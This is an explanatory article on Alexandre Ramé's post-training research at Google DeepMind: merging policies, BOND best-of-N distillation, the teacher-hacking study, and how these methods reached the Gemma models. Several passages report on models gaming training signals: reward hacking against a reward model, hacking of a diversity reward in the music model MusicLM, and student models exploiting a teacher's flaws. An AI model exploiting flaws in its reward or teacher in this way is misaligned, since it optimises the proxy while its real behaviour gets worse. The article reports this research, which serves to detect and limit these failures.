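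Three rounds with two policies per round took 46,000 training steps, against 9,000 for a single run, and some of the improvement may come from the extra training. Ramé and colleagues called the extra computation "a feature rather than a bug", because it let developers use more computing power to get a better-aligned model. The runs within each round can be done in parallel.

### Later tests

Researchers now often merge policies to combine skills. Training a single policy on many tasks at once requires running all the training environments together, so it can be easier to train specialists and merge them. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites UI-TARS2, a computer-using agent, as an industrial example of this approach.

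Some results are encouraging. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks and merged them in pairs. With plain averaging, models trained with reinforcement learning lost 17% of their specialist performance on average, and models trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers, lost 22%. With TIES, which removes conflicting changes before merging, the losses were 7.1% and 19%. Ren and colleagues attributed the difference partly to reinforcement learning changing the weights much less. On logic puzzles, however, even the models trained with reinforcement learning lost 56% under plain averaging.

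Ramé's claim for rewarded soups allows a mixture to score below the better of its two policies, as long as it at least matches their average score. But Wu and colleagues found mixtures that scored below that average. They used models that different developers had trained on program-checked rewards and published. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored 72.5% and 80.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their weight average scored 63.0%, worse than either of them and than the model they had both started from, which scored 71.5%. When Wu and colleagues averaged two models from supervised fine-tuning, the result was slightly better than either.

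They blamed how this kind of reinforcement learning changes a model. It leaves many weights almost untouched, and separate runs change the model in directions nearly at right angles to each other. The angles can't be the whole explanation, because WARP's policies had them too and merged well. But WARP's two runs shared the same data, reward and settings, whereas Wu and colleagues' models came from different training recipes. This difference probably matters more, and it weakens the hope that people could train policies independently and merge them later.

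Better merging methods recover some of the loss. Yuan and colleagues noticed that if a weight has changed in only one of three agents, averaging cuts that change to a third, a problem related to the shrinkage that WARP avoids with spherical interpolation. Yuan and colleagues' method averages only the weights that have changed in several agents and keeps or enlarges the other changes. They reported that the merged agent could outperform the specialists at their own tasks. On Wu and colleagues' pair of mathematics models, however, the same method scored 53.5%, even lower than plain averaging. Wu and colleagues' own method, which resolves conflicts in favour of the model more sensitive to the weight in question, reached 70.8%, still below both originals.

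Elaborate methods may not always be necessary. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Merged specialists did about as well as one agent trained on everything, and a more sophisticated merge did no better than a simple one. The methods differed by only one or two tasks, too few to tell them apart.

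## What does he work on at Google DeepMind now, and what has he said about alignment?

Ramé is a research scientist in post-training for Gemma, Google's family of models that anyone can download. The latest dated evidence of this job is the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026), which lists him among about 75 core contributors. The list is alphabetical and doesn't show who did what, but it also includes five of his six WARM co-authors.

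Two of those five say they lead the work. Hussenot writes on his homepage that he leads the Gemma post-training team, which aims to build capable models that run on people's own devices. Dadashi writes on his homepage that he has led Gemma post-training since late 2023, and lists the versions from Gemma 1 to Gemma 3n. Neither page is dated, so Hussenot may have taken over after Gemma 3n, or they may share the job.

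Ramé is also the ninth author of the 2024 Gemma 2 report. His Hugging Face profile lists the reports on Gemma 3 and on Gemini 2.5, one of Google's larger commercial models, among his papers. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Yang, Sellergren and colleagues, 2025) lists him as a contributor to a medical version of Gemma. These author lists are so long that they reveal little about his part. His research papers with the same group since WARP are more informative, and three of them are about distillation.

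### BOND

Best-of-*N* sampling uses a reward model to get better answers from a policy without more training. The policy writes *N* answers, the reward model scores them, and you keep the best. This works well, but each final answer takes *N* times as much computation to produce. In *BOND* ("Best-of-N Distillation"), Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to give, in one attempt, the kind of answer that best-of-*N* would have picked.

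They first worked out what distribution of answers the policy should aim for. Let *p*<sub>≤</sub>(*y*) be the probability that a random answer from the original policy scores no higher than *y*, and let *p*<sub><</sub>(*y*) be the probability that it scores lower. Best-of-*N* returns *y* if all *N* answers score no higher than *y* and at least one of them is *y* itself. If different answers never tie, the probability of this is

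*P*(best of *N* is *y*) = *p*<sub>≤</sub>(*y*)<sup>*N*</sup> − *p*<sub><</sub>(*y*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt: a poor one 50% of the time, a fair one 30% and a good one 20%. Best-of-*N* changes the proportions as follows.

| Answer | One draw | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor | 50% | 25% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Fair | 30% | 39% | 35% | 3% |
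| Good | 20% | 36% | 59% | 97% |

BOND uses only the ranking of the answers. If the reward model scored the good answer 1,000 instead of 10, the table would stay the same, whereas ordinary RLHF would push the policy much harder toward that answer. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that this makes BOND harder to hack. But it doesn't help when the reward model ranks a bad answer first.

They also showed that best-of-*N* is the solution to an ordinary RLHF problem whose reward is roughly the logarithm of *p*<sub>≤</sub>(*y*). The strength of the KL penalty, β, is 1/(*N* − 1), so choosing *N* sets β. Because of the logarithm, avoiding bad answers counts for more than finding excellent ones. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while going from the 50th to the 100th adds only 0.7.

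To train the policy towards this target, the team needed a measure of how far away it was. KL divergence gives a different result depending on which distribution comes first, so they used a weighted average of both directions, the Jeffreys divergence:

*J* = (1 − *w*) KL(best-of-*N* ‖ policy) + *w* KL(policy ‖ best-of-*N*)

The first term is large when the policy rarely gives answers that best-of-*N* often returns. Fine-tuning on best-of-*N* answers can reduce it, but the policy may then produce too wide a range of answers. The second term is large when the policy gives answers that best-of-*N* would rarely return. Reducing only this term can leave the policy with a narrow range of answers. In a test on news summaries with *N* = 8, weighting the terms equally reduced both, and the policy's answers ranked about as high as with the second term alone.

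A large *N* takes a lot of compute even during training, because the policy needs many sample answers for every prompt. The team avoided this by repeating a small step. If you take two answers, each the best of two, and keep the better one, you have the best of four. Ten rounds correspond to the best of 1,024. BOND therefore trains the policy to match the best of two answers from an anchor, a copy of the policy that is updated as the policy improves. On the news summaries, policies with a fixed *N* of 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving, while those with a moving anchor continued to gain reward. Both approaches had essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL.

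The version for large models, J-BOND, uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the anchor, as WARP does. For each prompt, the policy writes one answer and the anchor writes two. The policy then learns in two ways:

- It imitates the better of the anchor's two answers.
- It receives a penalty of log 16, about 2.8, if its own answer scores below both of the anchor's, and no penalty otherwise.

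The number 16 makes this crude penalty match the exact formula, on average, for an answer of median quality. Such an answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is a quarter of log 16, or log 2. The exact formula gives it a reward of log 0.5, or −log 2, which is the same penalty.

On Gemma 7B, J-BOND gained more reward for the same KL than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, at any of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1, and it did not require choosing a strength in advance. However, the reward came from the same model used to train the policies, so part of the gain could be reward hacking. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell independently proposed the same objective at about the same time, but used only the second KL term. Sessa and colleagues considered the combination of both terms and the moving anchor critical for the best results.

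### Distillation and teacher hacking

The teacher in BOND is an improved version of the student. *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* (Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to MusicLM, a Google text-to-music model. Ramé and Sarah Perrin are both credited with advising the project. Classifier-free guidance, or CFG, improves a generator's output by running it with both the user's prompt and a negative one, such as "Bad audio quality", then steering away from the second result. This doubles the computation and makes the pieces more alike. The team trained MusicLM to imitate its own guided output in a single run, with an extra reward when two pieces from the same prompt differed. They then averaged the weights of a version trained for quality alone and one trained with a strong diversity reward, as in rewarded soups. Compared with the original model using CFG, the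 averaged model won 57% of human comparisons for diversity and 51% for quality, counting ties as half. But the diversity reward was open to hacking, and some models added too much background drumming. The version with the strongest diversity reward beat the original model without CFG on the automatic diversity measure, but people rated the two as equally diverse.

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from a larger teacher model, which has flaws. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the student can exploit those flaws, much as a policy exploits a reward model. Daniil Tiapkin, a researcher at École Polytechnique, led the work during an internship at Google DeepMind, and Ramé was one of six co-authors from the company.

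Ramé and his co-authors defined teacher hacking as a stage of training in which the student model keeps getting closer to the teacher model but further from the right behaviour. For example, a student might first learn from its teacher how to pick out the main points of an article, then start inventing dates as the teacher does. An overfitted student does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas a student that hacks its teacher gets better at imitating it on new prompts too.

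With real data it is hard to measure the distance to the right behaviour, since nobody has a complete description of it. The team therefore let a third model, the oracle, define what was right. In the main experiment the oracle had 3 billion parameters, the teacher 800 million and the student 250 million. All three came from Google's T5 family. The experiment had three parts:

1. The oracle summarised 25,000 news articles, and both the teacher and the student trained on the results.
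2. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token on summaries of 200,000 articles, without further help from the oracle.
3. The team measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on articles held back from training.

Teacher hacking appeared when the teacher wrote its summaries once and the student went through them 50 times. The student's distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. When the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for each pass, the distance from the oracle didn't rise. It also stayed stable when the student went through the fixed summaries only one to three times.

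Tiapkin and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training data mattered most. They kept the number of summaries the same but used two summaries each of half the articles, or five each of a fifth. The student matched the teacher almost as well as before but ended up further from the oracle. They suggested that developers use more varied prompts or generate several answers to each prompt in advance if generating new answers throughout training is impractical. Two or three answers per prompt reduced the problem.

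They also found a possible warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. With new summaries, the distance between student and teacher fell in a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, but with fixed summaries it departed from that line when hacking set in. The models were tiny by current standards, so the experiments show that teacher hacking can happen, but not how often it happens when large models are trained, and short training runs would avoid it anyway.

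### What reached Google's models

Google used BOND before the paper came out. Sessa and colleagues report that Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1, two RecurrentGemma models and CodeGemma 1.1, a version for programming. Ramé and colleagues compared WARP with Gemma 1.1, so WARP's modest lead was over a model already trained with BOND.

The clearest evidence that Google adopted Ramé's own methods is in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025). The team distilled a large teacher model into each model, then applied reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP. They did not explain the improvements when describing the techniques. They cite research on having the student model write the answers during distillation, one of the approaches that prevented teacher hacking in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments.

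Gemma 3, released in early 2025, still got some of its training rewards from averaged reward models trained on human feedback, as in WARM. Other rewards came from running the model's code or checking its answers to mathematics problems.

Gemma 3 was much better than Gemma 2. Its largest version scored 89.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 55.6% for the largest Gemma 2. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, it had a preliminary rating of 1338, compared with 1220 for the older model. That gap means people would prefer the newer model's answer about two thirds of the time.

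The Gemma Team credits its new post-training recipe with much of this improvement, but the results don't show how much BOND, WARM or WARP contributed. Gemma 3 also had a different architecture and more training data, and its recipe included distillation and new rewards. Isolating one method's effect would require training the same model with and without it. The team's published comparisons of this kind focus on architecture and vision, with one on the size of the teacher used for distillation.

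The evidence is weaker for Gemma 4. The Gemma Team describes its post-training as "similar" to Gemma 3's, with the major addition of a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team does not name BOND, WARM or WARP, and it publishes no tests of them. It probably still uses some version of these methods, but it could have dropped any one of them and still called the post-training "similar".

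The largest Gemma 4 model scored 89.2% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, against 20.8% for the largest Gemma 3. The Gemma 4 model's Arena rating in June 2026 was 1451, compared with 1366 for Gemma 3 and 1508 for the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The thinking mode probably accounts for much of the gain in mathematics, so these scores are even weaker evidence about the value of model merging than the earlier ones.

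### His public statements

In the abstract of his 2023 thesis, Ramé writes that alignment is critical to addressing the ethical concerns raised by the rapid growth of deep learning. He presents rewarded soups as a step towards AI "aligned with the world in all its diversity".

In the introduction he connects his earlier work on distribution shift to fairness, which makes improving a model's robustness to unfamiliar data partly an ethical task. A model trained on few examples from a minority group can fail more often for members of that group. He says such errors can do serious harm in facial recognition, loan approvals and medical diagnosis. Networks can also copy biases in their data, and they tend to rely on the simplest features available even when others would be fairer.

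He is also hopeful about AI. He compares a successful AI revolution to the industrial revolution, with machines extending people's intellectual abilities as they once extended physical ones, and lists education, healthcare and climate research among the possible uses. But he writes that new abilities have appeared abruptly as language models have grown, and that this raises questions about what larger models could do and what risks they would bring. In an appendix on societal impacts, he cites research on diversity in human teams, including a 2015 paper on gender and length of experience in software teams on GitHub.

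His later statements on the subject are in co-authored papers, so they represent a shared position. Tiapkin and colleagues warn that distillation can pass unsafe behaviour from teacher to student. Cideron and colleagues suggest that rewarding diversity in text or images could lead to fairer representation and a wider range of opinions. In these statements, he and his co-authors take no position on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation.
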